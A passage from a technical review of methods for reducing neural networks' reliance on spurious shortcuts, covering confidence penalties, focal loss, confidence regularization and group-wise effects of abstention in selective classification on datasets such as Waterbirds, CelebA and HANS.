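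However, this was not the plain penalty. The researchers used a variant that pulls the output $\hat y$ toward a target $\gamma$ instead of toward zero,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(\hat y - \gamma)^2$$

and gave each class its own strength and target. For dark hair, these were $\lambda = 0.088$ and $\gamma = 0.44$. For blond hair, they were $\lambda = 0.012$ and $\gamma = 2.5$. They chose the four values for the best worst-group performance, which requires group labels at the tuning stage even though the training loss doesn't use them.

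The settings restrain confidence in dark hair much more than confidence in blond hair, so an ambiguous image becomes more likely to be classified as blond. For an image whose label is certain, we calculate that the best-fitting confidence is 0.98 if the hair is blond. If the hair is dark, it is only 0.82 when positive outputs mean "blond", or 0.87 if the formula instead measures the output in the direction of the correct class.

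This shift helps with blond men, the smallest group, whom standard training tends to classify as dark-haired, but it would help even if the network had learned nothing new about hair. A network that predicts "blond" more readily also makes more mistakes on dark-haired people, who form about 85% of the data, and the 3-point fall in average accuracy is consistent with this. The researchers introduced the separate settings to correct for this class imbalance, with dark-haired people outnumbering blond people by 5.65 to 1.

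It is unclear how much of the 43-point gain comes from this correction. One could find out by giving standard training the same advantage, with different class weights or a shifted decision threshold, and tuning it for worst-group accuracy on the same images. The published comparison doesn't include such a baseline. It also gives no results for the plain penalty on CelebA, beyond the remark that the variant seemed to work better. It reports only accuracy, so we can't tell how confident the model was in its remaining errors on blond men.

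### Medical images

In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) tested the method on a shortcut they had created. They trained networks to detect cancer in images of prostate tissue and added 16 small squares to 25% of the benign training images but only 2.5% of the cancerous ones. The classes were the same size, so class imbalance played no role. In the test set, every cancerous image had the squares and no benign image did.

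| Training | Accuracy | Share of cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 75.2% | 52.3% |
| Spectral decoupling | 83.7% | 71.5% |
| Weight decay, squares on all training images | 87.5% | 83.2% |

The last row shows how accurate the networks could be without the shortcut. Spectral decoupling closed about two-thirds of the gap in accuracy, but only in the variant with four settings, which Pohjonen and colleagues tuned on the test images. The plain penalty did not help. Small changes to the four settings reduced accuracy considerably, and the researchers treat the result only as a demonstration that the method can influence which features a network learns.

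Even that interpretation may be too favorable. The researchers chose a penalty for benign images about 139 times as strong as the one for cancerous images, which again favors one class. If accuracy is the average over the two classes, the share of benign images classified correctly fell from about 98% to 96%, while the share of cancers found rose by 19 points. A network that predicted "cancer" more readily could produce a similar change. The researchers also compared maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions and found no significant difference between the two training methods.

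In a second experiment, Pohjonen and colleagues used a shortcut that occurs in real data. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, first on images in which positive and negative cases came from similar sources. They then added a large collection of negative cases from a single hospital, which let a network do well by recognizing where an image came from. On X-rays from other sources, the AUROC fell by 0.065 with one method and 0.067 with the other, although the training set was more than ten times as large. They conclude that spectral decoupling did not prevent the networks from using the shortcut.

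They also state that spectral decoupling had the higher AUROC on both training sets, but the values in their text are higher for weight decay, at 0.812 against 0.778 and 0.747 against 0.711. The labels may have been switched. This doesn't affect the conclusion about the shortcut, because AUROC fell by almost the same amount with both methods.

The plain penalty did help with other changes in the images. Compared with weight decay, it raised accuracy by 9.5 points on prostate tissue from another hospital and by 12.4 points on heavily blurred images. The researchers tuned it on separate validation images for these tests, so these gains are more credible than the gain with the squares. The gains suggest that the network had learned something different, but not necessarily that it relied less on a shortcut. The networks with the logit penalty also had no weight decay, so the comparison changed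 two things at once.

### Weight decay and shortcuts

Weight decay can also keep logits small, because smaller weights tend to produce smaller outputs. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that it can gradually move a network away from a shortcut. In their theory, a solution that relies on the shortcut has larger weights than one that relies on the core feature. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a constant factor at each step, so the time it takes to leave the shortcut grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two sizes:

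$$T \propto \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{shortcut}}}{V_{\text{core}}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay, and $V$ the squared length of the weight vector. The theory works only if the shortcut solution has the larger weights, and Truong and Truong define it that way. But they also say that networks find the shortcut first because it has the smaller weights. If that were true, weight decay would favor the shortcut.

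Their CelebA experiment tested three strengths of weight decay, with two random seeds each. The networks had to recognize smiles, with blond hair as the possible shortcut. Worst-group accuracy fell slightly as weight decay increased, from 89.1% to 88.0% and then 87.0%. These figures aren't comparable to the 40% that standard training reached in the experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues, which used a different task. Average accuracy was between 90.2% and 90.9%, so the worst group was less than 2 points below average with the weakest weight decay. That left little reliance on the shortcut for stronger weight decay to remove.

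On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7.2% and 9.3% for all six weight decay strengths, although the strongest was 10,000 times the weakest. The network had only six layers, and its worst-group accuracy was far below the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for standard training with a much larger network. The result shows that weight decay didn't substantially improve a very poor classifier, but it is weaker evidence about how weight decay would affect a good one.

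The evidence is more mixed for CIFAR-10 images with a border whose color matched the class 95% of the time in training. For the small network, accuracy on images without borders was 58% to 69% with weak weight decay, 55% to 58% with intermediate and 26% to 44% with strong. For the larger ResNet-18, intermediate weight decay was best, at 69.8% against 60.0% for weak and 49.5% for strong. These are single runs, but intermediate weight decay may sometimes help.

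This does not refute the case for spectral decoupling. Pezeshki and colleagues say that gradient starvation occurs under weight decay, which is why they replace weight decay with a penalty on the logits. Truong and Truong did not test a logit penalty, and they measured accuracy and weight size, not confidence.

### LogitNorm and unfamiliar images

LogitNorm may have similar effects, but most of the experiments by Wei and colleagues measure how well it detects unfamiliar images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on six other collections, including textures, street numbers and photographs of scenes. With a threshold that 95% of familiar images pass, LogitNorm reduced the share of unfamiliar images that also passed from 49.5% to 15.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100.

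They also tried penalizing the length of the logit vector, which is similar to spectral decoupling except that spectral decoupling penalizes the squared length. The table compares the three methods on CIFAR-10. The AUROC measures how well each method separates familiar from unfamiliar images, averaged over the six collections. The unfamiliar images in the two middle columns are street numbers.

| Training | Logit length, familiar | Logit length, unfamiliar | AUROC |
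|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.80 | 10.91 | 0.916 |
| Penalty on logit length | 1.90 | 1.74 | 0.733 |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 0.969 |

The penalty shortened the logits on familiar and unfamiliar images by almost the same factor, and the AUROC was much worse than after standard training. LogitNorm shortened the logits much more on unfamiliar images. A logit penalty can therefore lower confidence everywhere without helping to identify the images where confidence should be lower, at least when those images are unfamiliar. Wei and colleagues had trouble training with strong penalties, so a weaker one might have done better.

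LogitNorm also drastically lowers confidence on familiar images. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 66.95%, compared with 3.20% for standard training. With an accuracy of 94.7%, this implies an average confidence of about 28%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.41%, slightly better than the 0.66% for standard training after the same correction. Low confidence on minority errors after LogitNorm training would therefore be uninformative unless the comparison matched the average confidence of the LogitNorm and standard models.

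*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined how LogitNorm affects a network's internal features. After training on CIFAR-10, the features varied mostly along a few directions and hardly at all along many others. This is roughly the opposite of what we'd expect if limiting the logits led a network to learn a richer set of features. The result isn't conclusive, because a network could still encode the bird in one of the few remaining directions, and the researchers did not check what the directions represented.

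Their extension, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance between an image's features and the boundaries that separate the predicted class from the others. On ImageNet, its AUROC averaged 0.932 across the more distant unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.852 for standard training and 0.915 for LogitNorm.

With two classes, this extension has the same problem as LogitNorm. There is only one boundary, and the distance to it is $|\Delta| / \lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the logits and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the final layer's weights for the two classes. The normalized gap is therefore

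$$\frac{\Delta}{|\Delta| / \lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert} = \pm \lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert$$

which is the same size for every image. As written, the loss gives the network no reason to change its features, and the method would need modification before anyone could test it on Waterbirds or CelebA.

### Images that contain only the shortcut

A detector should reject an image that contains the shortcut but no object, because the image belongs to none of the classes. This is harder than rejecting a street number, because the network associates the shortcut with one of the classes. The colored images without digits are an example. After standard training, the network's predictions on them had an entropy of 0.00, which means it was practically certain, so a detector that rejects low-confidence images would have accepted nearly all of them. The L2 penalty lowered this confidence, but the experiment did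 not test whether the penalty separated these images from ordinary ones.

Neither Wei and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues included such images in their main experiments. Some of their collections of unfamiliar images show scenes, but they did not specifically select scenes that usually appear with a particular class in training. LogitNorm's results on these scenes also varied widely. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the share of unfamiliar images that passed the threshold fell from 67.9% to 13.9% for one collection of scenes, but only from 81.1% to 80.2% for another.

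LogitNorm may do less well on images that contain only the shortcut. Ding and colleagues show that the length of the logit vector is roughly proportional to the length of the feature vector, and that unfamiliar images tend to have short feature vectors. But if the network uses forests to recognize landbirds, an image of an empty forest may not have a short feature vector. The length of the feature vector, which matters for the network's confidence, would then not distinguish the image from familiar ones.

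Results on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data give this some support. LogitNorm lowered the AUROC for detecting such images from 0.760 to 0.746 on ImageNet and from 0.803 to 0.785 on CIFAR-100, but raised it from 0.880 to 0.923 on CIFAR-10. However, the similarity in these tests is between whole categories of images, while an empty forest resembles a landbird photograph in its background, the feature that causes the minority errors.

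## Penalties aimed at examples the shortcut explains

Label smoothing gives every training image the same target confidence, whether or not the background already predicts its label. A more selective penalty requires identifying the training examples that the shortcut explains. Researchers do this with a second model that is given only the shortcut as input, or one trained so briefly that it has learned little else. They then soften the main model's targets, or reduce the weight of the loss, on the examples the second model gets right. Most tests of this idea use text, where some shortcuts are easy to measure.

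### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The MNLI training set has about 392,000 such pairs. When the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, the label is usually "entailment", so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut.

HANS is a test set on which this shortcut misleads models. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although the words are almost the same. Half of the pairs are entailed and half are not, with "neutral" and "contradiction" both counted as non-entailment. A model that relies only on word overlap labels every pair as entailed, so its accuracy is 50%.

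The non-entailed pairs correspond to a minority group much smaller than the one in Waterbirds. In *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) found only about 250 pairs in MNLI that contradict the overlap heuristics, less than 0.1% of the training set.

### Confidence regularization

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, introduced confidence regularization, which involves three models. The first is a small classifier that sees only overlap features, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. Its probability for the correct label, $\beta$, measures how well the shortcut explains a training example. The second model, the teacher, is a BERT language model that learns from the full sentences by standard training. The third is another BERT model, which learns from softened versions of the teacher's probabilities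 $\hat p$:

$$\text{target}_j = \frac{\hat p_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k \hat p_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

This is temperature scaling with $T = 1/(1-\beta)$, but each training example has its own temperature. The target is uniform if the shortcut gives the correct label probability 1, and equals the teacher's output if that probability is 0.

Suppose the correct label is "entailment", and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.96 and each of the other two labels 0.02. If the shortcut-only model gives "entailment" 0.8, the exponent is 0.2. The powers are $0.96^{0.2} = 0.992$ and $0.02^{0.2} = 0.457$, and dividing by their sum of 1.906 gives targets of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24. If the shortcut-only model gives "entailment" only 0.1, the exponent is 0.9 and the targets are 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03. The final model therefore learns to predict with low confidence on the first example and high confidence on the second.

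Averaged over five runs, accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.3%. The gain came mostly from pairs where the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise (52.7% to 66.5%) or a complete grammatical unit of it (57.9% to 67.2%). A competing method, which trains the main model in combination with the shortcut-only model, did equally well on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set.

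Utama and colleagues also trained the final model on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities, which requires no knowledge of the shortcut. HANS accuracy reached 64.4%, so this step accounts for 3.3 of the 8 points gained. The other 4.7 points required information about which examples the shortcut explains.

Utama and colleagues also measured calibration, but only on MNLI, where ECE fell from 9.0% to 5.4%. They did not compare this with temperature scaling. For HANS, they plotted a histogram of confidence on one type of non-entailed pair. Confidence was lower than after standard training, and the more confident predictions were more often right. This is encouraging, but they did not calculate mean confidence on errors or compare it with confidence on correct MNLI answers.

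That comparison matters because the method softens the targets for majority-group examples, which the model mostly gets right. On Waterbirds, for example, suppose the shortcut-only model has learned the background frequencies and the teacher assigns every correct label a probability of 0.99. The target for a landbird on land then falls to 0.52, while the target for a waterbird on land stays at 0.99.

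In the earlier two-class sum, this leaves landbirds on land with a logit gap of 0.07. If the shortcut part and the core part both contribute positively, neither can exceed 0.07, even if the network memorizes the minority images. The network could still misclassify a new waterbird in a forest, but with a confidence of at most 0.52, whereas a blanket penalty such as label smoothing of 0.1 allows up to 0.95. However, correct answers on landbirds in forests would also have a confidence of 0.52, so the errors wouldn't be any easier to find.

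The method worked less well on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to recognize duplicate questions. Overlap features alone gave the right answer for almost 80% of the training pairs, and $\beta$ was above 0.8 for 53% of them, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most of the softened targets were close to uniform, which left the final model with little to learn from. On PAWS, a test set of question pairs with very similar words, accuracy on non-duplicates rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%. Accuracy on ordinary duplicates fell from 88.4% to 85.0%.

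### Finding the examples without knowing the shortcut

In a follow-up, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) removed the need to describe the shortcut in advance. They replaced the classifier based on overlap features with a shallow model, a copy of BERT trained for three epochs on only 2,000 MNLI examples. They expected such a model to pick up simple patterns first.

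To check this, they added a number to 30% of the MNLI pairs as an artificial shortcut, and the number usually matched the label. Early in training, BERT was right on almost every test pair with a matching number and wrong on almost every pair with a misleading one.

The shallow model has to be overconfident for the method to work. After one epoch on 5,000 examples, most of its predictions had a confidence of about 0.4. With such similar values of $\beta$, the penalty would soften every target by roughly the same amount. The researchers therefore chose a training length at which over 90% of the shallow model's predictions had a confidence above 0.9, although only 60% to 70% of them were right.

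With this shallow model, confidence regularization raised HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 67.7% and lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.6 points. It also raised accuracy on four other inference datasets by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The version aimed at word overlap raised accuracy on two of these four and slightly lowered it on the other two, so a less specific penalty may generalize better.

But the shallow model also selects examples that no shortcut explains. Ten shallow models were right on 79% to 85% of the pairs that overlap features could solve and on 56% to 59% of the pairs that those features could not, compared with 33% for guessing among three labels. Some pairs in the second group may contain another shortcut, such as a negation in the hypothesis, but others may simply be easy. Confidence regularization softens the targets for both.

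Another shallow model failed to train and guessed at random. If it had given each label a probability of about a third, every target would have had a temperature of 1.5, and the method would no longer have targeted the examples the shortcut explains. Utama and colleagues note that such a failure is easy to spot from the model's accuracy. They evaluated the final models on the challenge sets by accuracy or F1 (a score that combines precision and recall), not by their confidence on the remaining errors.

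### Debiased focal loss

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, aimed focal loss at the shortcut in a similar way. Debiased focal loss takes each example's weight from the shortcut-only model instead of the model in training:

$$L = -(1-b_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y$$

Here $b_y$ is the shortcut-only model's probability for the correct label, and $p_y$ is the main model's. A minority example keeps its high weight even after the main model has memorized it, but by then $\log p_y$ is close to zero, so the example has little further effect on training.

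Like the ordinary version, debiased focal loss leaves the best-fitting confidence at 1 when the label is certain. Its effect is to change the balance between groups. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the images with a given background are landbirds, and the shortcut-only model has learned this frequency. The total weights of the two classes are then

$$\text{landbirds: } q(1-q)^{\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{waterbirds: } (1-q)\,q^{\gamma}$$

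At $\gamma = 1$ the two are equal, so the background no longer predicts the label. At $\gamma = 2$, the default setting used by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, the weighting reverses the shortcut. A network that could use only the background would predict "waterbird" for every forest, with 98.4% confidence. It would get every minority image right and make very confident errors on the majority.

A network that also uses the bird need not go this far, but the results suggest that weaker networks partly do. On SNLI, another inference dataset, the shortcut-only model received only the hypothesis as input. InferSent, an older sentence encoder, improved from 68.9% to 73.1% on the hard test pairs, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, but its accuracy on the whole test set fell from 84.2% to 73.5%. BERT gained 2.5 points on the hard pairs and lost only 1.0 overall.

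Debiased focal loss raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.9% to 69.3% when the shortcut-only model used word overlap and sentence structure. When the shortcut-only model instead read only the hypothesis, BERT's HANS accuracy was 60.6%, no better than with standard training, but its accuracy on hard MNLI pairs still rose by 1.4 points. Combining the two shortcut-only models improved accuracy on both tests. The penalty therefore helped only with shortcuts that the shortcut-only model had captured.

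Besides accuracy, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured the correlation between the main model's loss and the shortcut-only model's loss across examples. The correlation fell, which indicates that the main model relied less on the shortcut. The fall does not show whether the remaining errors were less confident, because the correlation can also fall when a model makes fewer shortcut errors.

### Ordinary focal loss on HANS

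To find out whether focal loss needs the second model, Rajič and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with the ordinary version. They tried five strengths and stopped each run when validation loss was lowest. A strength of $\gamma = 5$ worked best on HANS, but it lowered accuracy on MNLI overall and reduced accuracy on MNLI's hard pairs from 76.1% to 74.4%. The table shows accuracy before and after each change in training.

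| Method | Source of information about the shortcut | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss, γ = 5, early stopping | None | 83.8 → 82.7 | 52.2 → 59.5 |
| Focal loss, best γ for HANS, no early stopping | None | 84.1 → 84.1 | 64.8 → 65.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | Overlap and syntax features | 84.5 → 84.0 | 61.9 → 69.3 |
| Confidence regularization | Overlap features | 84.3 → 84.3 | 61.1 → 69.1 |
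| Confidence regularization | Shallow model | 84.5 → 83.9 | 61.5 → 67.7 |

Leaving out early stopping raised the accuracy of standard training on HANS by 12.6 points, more than any strength of focal loss did. In these longer runs, focal loss added only 0.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. The researchers had also chosen its strength using HANS itself.

The gain in the shorter runs may not reflect a better understanding of the sentences either. Averaged over the three types of HANS pairs, the network classified 99.6% of entailed pairs and 4.8% of non-entailed pairs correctly after standard training. These figures were 92.0% and 27.1% at $\gamma = 5$, and 19.8% and 92.7% at $\gamma = 10$, where the network rejected entailment for most pairs of both kinds. Stronger focal loss seems to have moved the network from one default answer to the other, with overall accuracy highest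 somewhere in between.

Rajič and colleagues also added HANS examples to the training set. With 1,000 of them, standard training reached 94.2% on the HANS test, but focal loss at $\gamma = 5$ reached only 67.6%. If focal loss directed learning toward rare, difficult examples, it should have benefited most from the added ones. The researchers suspect that early stopping ended training too soon for focal loss to show this benefit.

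Rajič and colleagues plotted histograms of the probability that the models gave the correct label. With stronger focal loss, these probabilities moved toward 0.5 on the MNLI test set, including for examples that the network classified correctly. This resembles the general fall in confidence that focal loss caused on CIFAR-10. They didn't report the mean confidence on errors or how well confidence separated errors from correct answers. The histograms don't show confidence on errors either, because with three labels, the probability of the correct label doesn't determine the probability of the wrong label that the model chose.

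### Separating signal from bias in images

*Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias* (Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues, 2023) applied the same kind of weight to images without specifying the shortcut in advance. They trained two classifiers at once. The loss for the first gives more weight to images it already classifies well, which encourages it to learn whatever is easiest. The second uses the debiased focal loss, with the first classifier's probability as $b_y$ and an exponent of at most 1. The two classifiers use separate internal representations, and a decoder reconstructs the image from both.

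On a version of colored digits, the color matched the digit in most of the training images. The test set had no such pattern.

| Training images with a misleading color | Standard training | Two classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 43.7% | 71.6% |
| 2% | 73.3% | 83.8% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 86.1% |
| 10% | 91.2% | 85.4% |
| 20% | 94.9% | 85.2% |

The method raised accuracy a great deal when misleading colors were rare but lowered it by almost 10 points when they appeared in a fifth of the images. Vandenhirtz and colleagues explain that color is then probably no longer easier to learn than shape. In that case, the first classifier also learns some of the shape, and its weights reduce the influence of the images from which the second could learn to recognize digits. One can't detect this from the training loss alone. The researchers measured only accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how confident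 the model was in its remaining errors.

### Mislabeled examples

Wrong labels can also make a second model select the wrong examples. Just Train Twice, for instance, trains a model, then gives the training images it misclassifies extra weight in a second round of training. These should be mostly minority images, but mislabeled majority images also count as errors.

Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, tested Just Train Twice on Waterbirds with some of the labels flipped. Its worst-group accuracy was 84.6% with correct labels. This fell to 56.5% with 10% of the labels flipped and to 6.0% with 20% flipped, far below the 64.9% of standard training.

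Confidence regularization could have a similar problem. If a landbird on a forest background is mislabeled "waterbird", a shortcut-only model gives that label a low probability, so the method hardly softens the target. If the teacher has memorized the wrong label, the final model learns to predict it with high confidence.

Oh and colleagues instead selected the images on which the first model's predictions had the highest entropy, since entropy does not depend on the label. This requires a first model that is not overconfident on minority images. They therefore trained it with an entropy penalty and a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, and averaged its predictions over several versions of the weights. The final model had no confidence penalty. Its worst-group accuracy was 82.8% with correct labels and 83.2% with 20% of the labels flipped.

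In a run with 30% of the labels flipped, up to 30% of the selected images belonged to minority groups, compared with about 5% of the training set. The first model was therefore unusually uncertain about minority images. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model trained with a confidence penalty can be less confident about minority images, but the penalty was only one of several changes to its training. The selection also mixed correct and incorrect predictions on training images. For the final model, Oh and colleagues reported accuracy but not confidence on errors.

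### Evidential alignment

A more recent method also uses uncertainty to find and correct reliance on a shortcut. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) starts with a network trained in the standard way and retrains only its last layer, in two stages.

In the first stage, the layer learns to output an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$ for each class instead of a logit. The predicted probabilities and the uncertainty $u$ are

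$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k}(e_k + 1)$$

With no evidence, the probabilities are uniform and the uncertainty is 1. The loss includes a penalty that grows as the evidence moves away from this state, so this stage has its own blanket confidence penalty.

In the second stage, the layer trains again on the same images, with a weight of 1 for those the first stage classified correctly and $u$ for those it misclassified. Because $u$ is never above 1, the formula as written can't give an error more weight than a correct answer, although Ye and colleagues describe it as giving misclassified images more weight in proportion to their uncertainty. It also gives the least weight to errors with the most evidence behind them, so if confident errors on minority groups are the problem, this weighting corrects them the least. With two classes and 18 units of evidence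 for the wrong one, the confidence is 19/20 = 0.95 and the weight is 2/20 = 0.1. With one unit, the confidence and the weight are both 0.67.

Worst-group accuracy nevertheless rose from 72.6% to 92.2% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 84.4% on CelebA, without group labels. The data may explain much of the gain on Waterbirds. Both stages used half of the validation set, in which each kind of bird appears about equally often on land and on water. The researchers also sampled the two classes equally in the second stage, so the background hardly predicted the label. In the same comparison, Kirichenko and colleagues' method, which retrains the last layer on data balanced with group labels, reached 92.9% on Waterbirds.

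The CelebA result is harder to explain this way, because men make up only 6% of the blond people in its validation set. Equal sampling of the two hair colors accounts for part of the improvement. In a separate test, adding the method's regularization to equal sampling raised worst-group accuracy further, but the test did not isolate the effect of the uncertainty weights.

Ye and colleagues plotted the first-stage uncertainty for colored digits and found that the most uncertain images lay near the minority groups. They also report that uncertainty correlated with group membership on all their datasets. They give only accuracy for the final models, so it is unknown whether confidence fell on the minority images these models still misclassify.

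## What happens when low confidence triggers abstention

Low confidence on a minority-group error is most useful if it makes the model abstain, so that a person can deal with the image instead. In selective classification, raising the confidence threshold makes the model answer fewer cases and usually lowers the average error rate among those answers, but the error rate may not fall for every group.

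### Accuracy by group as coverage drops

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets with a known shortcut. Two were Waterbirds and CelebA. The third, CheXpert-device, consists of chest X-rays on which a model has to detect fluid around the lung. The shortcut is a support device, such as the tube that drains the fluid. The other two datasets contain text. In one, a model has to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the shortcut is mentions of Christianity. The other is MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the shortcut is negation words. The researchers used standard training, without a confidence penalty, and measured accuracy in each group as they raised the threshold.

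As coverage dropped, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but worst-group accuracy fell on CelebA because the model's more confident predictions in that group were more often wrong. On Waterbirds, the X-rays and the online comments, worst-group accuracy rose at some coverages and fell at others. It rose steadily only on MNLI, from 65% at full coverage to 75% at half coverage, while accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

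This matters in practice because the worst group in the X-ray result tends to be patients with fluid around the lung but no support device, who may still be undiagnosed and untreated.

To judge whether abstention treated the groups equally, Jones and colleagues built a group-agnostic reference. At each threshold, they kept the same number of right and wrong answers as the real model gave, but drew them at random from all the model's right and wrong predictions, regardless of group. The real models did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group, even on MNLI. Results were similar when they measured confidence by how much predictions varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

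### When abstention helps a group

The explanation that Jones and colleagues give rests on the margin, which combines confidence and correctness in one number. For two classes, its size is half the gap between the logits. It is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. At a threshold $\tau$, the model gives right answers on images with margins above $\tau$, gives wrong answers on those below $-\tau$, and abstains on those in between. If $F(m)$ is the share of a group with a margin below $m$, the group's accuracy among answers is

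$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)+F(-\tau)}$$

A slightly higher threshold removes some right answers and some wrong ones. Accuracy rises if it removes a larger fraction of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones. With $f$ as the density of the margins, this condition is

$$\frac{f(-\tau)}{F(-\tau)} \geq \frac{f(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)}$$

Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions, abstention steadily improves the group's accuracy if its accuracy at full coverage is at least 50%, and steadily worsens it otherwise. These distributions must be "left-log-concave", which means that the logarithm of $F$ is concave to the left of the mean. They include normal distributions and equal mixtures of two normal distributions with the same spread.

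For example, suppose margins in three groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. A margin threshold of 1 corresponds to a confidence of 0.88.

| Mean margin | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Share answered at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33.2% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33.2% |
| 1.50 | 93.3% | 99.1% | 69.8% |

The worst group in CelebA resembles the first row because its accuracy was below 50% at full coverage. Waterbirds and CheXpert-device do not fit any row. Their worst groups started above 50%, but their margins had a longer tail on the side of confident errors, and accuracy rose and then fell as coverage dropped. The theory covers skewed distributions only when the skew favors the direction accuracy was already moving, so it does not predict this reversal.

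Even a group that benefits from abstention can fall further behind. If the second row describes 5% of the images and the third row the other 95%, the group-agnostic reference reaches 89.0% accuracy on the small group at this threshold, and the real model 68.2%. Jones and colleagues prove that a model never does better than the reference when the two groups' margins have the same log-concave distribution apart from a shift.

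They also derive a necessary condition for matching the reference at every threshold, for worst groups that start above 50% accuracy:

$$\frac{f_{\text{worst}}(0)}{f_{\text{others}}(0)} \geq \frac{1-A_{\text{worst}}(0)}{1-A_{\text{others}}(0)}$$

The left side compares how common borderline predictions are in the two groups, and the right side compares their error rates. In the example, the small group has 6 times the error rate of the other images but only 3 times the rate of borderline predictions, so too many of its errors are confident for it to meet the condition.

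A recent experiment fits the 50% rule well. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three pretrained models on Waterbirds without training them further. These models classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. The descriptions used either the words "waterbird" and "landbird" or the names of 200 species. The researchers set thresholds on separate images to reach a target coverage. The table shows the highest error rate of any group.

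| Model | Descriptions | 90% coverage | 80% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | Two bird types | 57.2% | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP | Two bird types | 73.0% | 76.7% | 78.6% |
| SigLIP | Two bird types | 51.2% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| OpenAI CLIP | Species | 30.6% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| LAION CLIP | Species | 30.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| SigLIP | Species | 6.7% | 5.3% | 3.5% |

Worst-group error rose with abstention in the three cases where it started above 50% and fell in the three where it started below. The increase for SigLIP is small, and the worst group may differ between coverage levels. But the pattern suggests that raising a group's accuracy above 50% may improve abstention more than lowering the model's confidence would.

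### Training for more equal accuracy

The theory led Jones and colleagues to try group DRO, which uses group labels during training. It made accuracy at full coverage much more similar across groups. Worst-group accuracy then rose consistently as coverage dropped, at about the same rate as for the group-agnostic reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

However, accuracy fell in two MNLI groups once the model was answering less than 1% of their examples. The researchers inspected the 20 most confident predictions from these groups and found that 17 of the examples had wrong labels.

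With group DRO, accuracies changed and the worst group's margin distribution became much more like the average one, with fewer confident errors. However, other training settings also differed. On Waterbirds, weight decay was 0.0001 for standard training and 1 for group DRO, and the learning rate was 100 times lower for group DRO. Since strong weight decay can keep logits small, the experiment does not isolate the effect of equalizing accuracy.

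A newer comparison of training losses, Surana's (2026) *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, had a very different result. Surana trained a small language model on 160,000 online comments with standard training, with extra weight for small groups, and with group DRO. After standard training, the overall error rate fell from 5.35% at full coverage to 0.75% at 70% coverage. The error rate on comments that mention white people was 19.9 points higher than on comments that mention no identity group at full coverage, and still 11.4 points higher at 70% coverage. With group DRO, the overall error rate rose as the model abstained more.

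Surana attributes this failure to poor calibration, because group DRO raised ECE from 1.3% to 13.4%. But ECE alone cannot explain it, since a uniform change in confidence can produce a high ECE without changing which examples the model answers first. Group DRO must have changed that order. It is unclear why this happened here and not in the earlier experiments. Jones and colleagues had four groups in their comment dataset, whereas Surana grouped comments by their label and the first identity they mention, and some of those groups were very small.

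Surana also counted confident errors directly. The table shows the share of harmless comments that each model gave a toxicity probability above 0.9.

| Comments that mention | Standard training | Extra weight for small groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| Muslims | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.0% | 6.4% | 3.2% |

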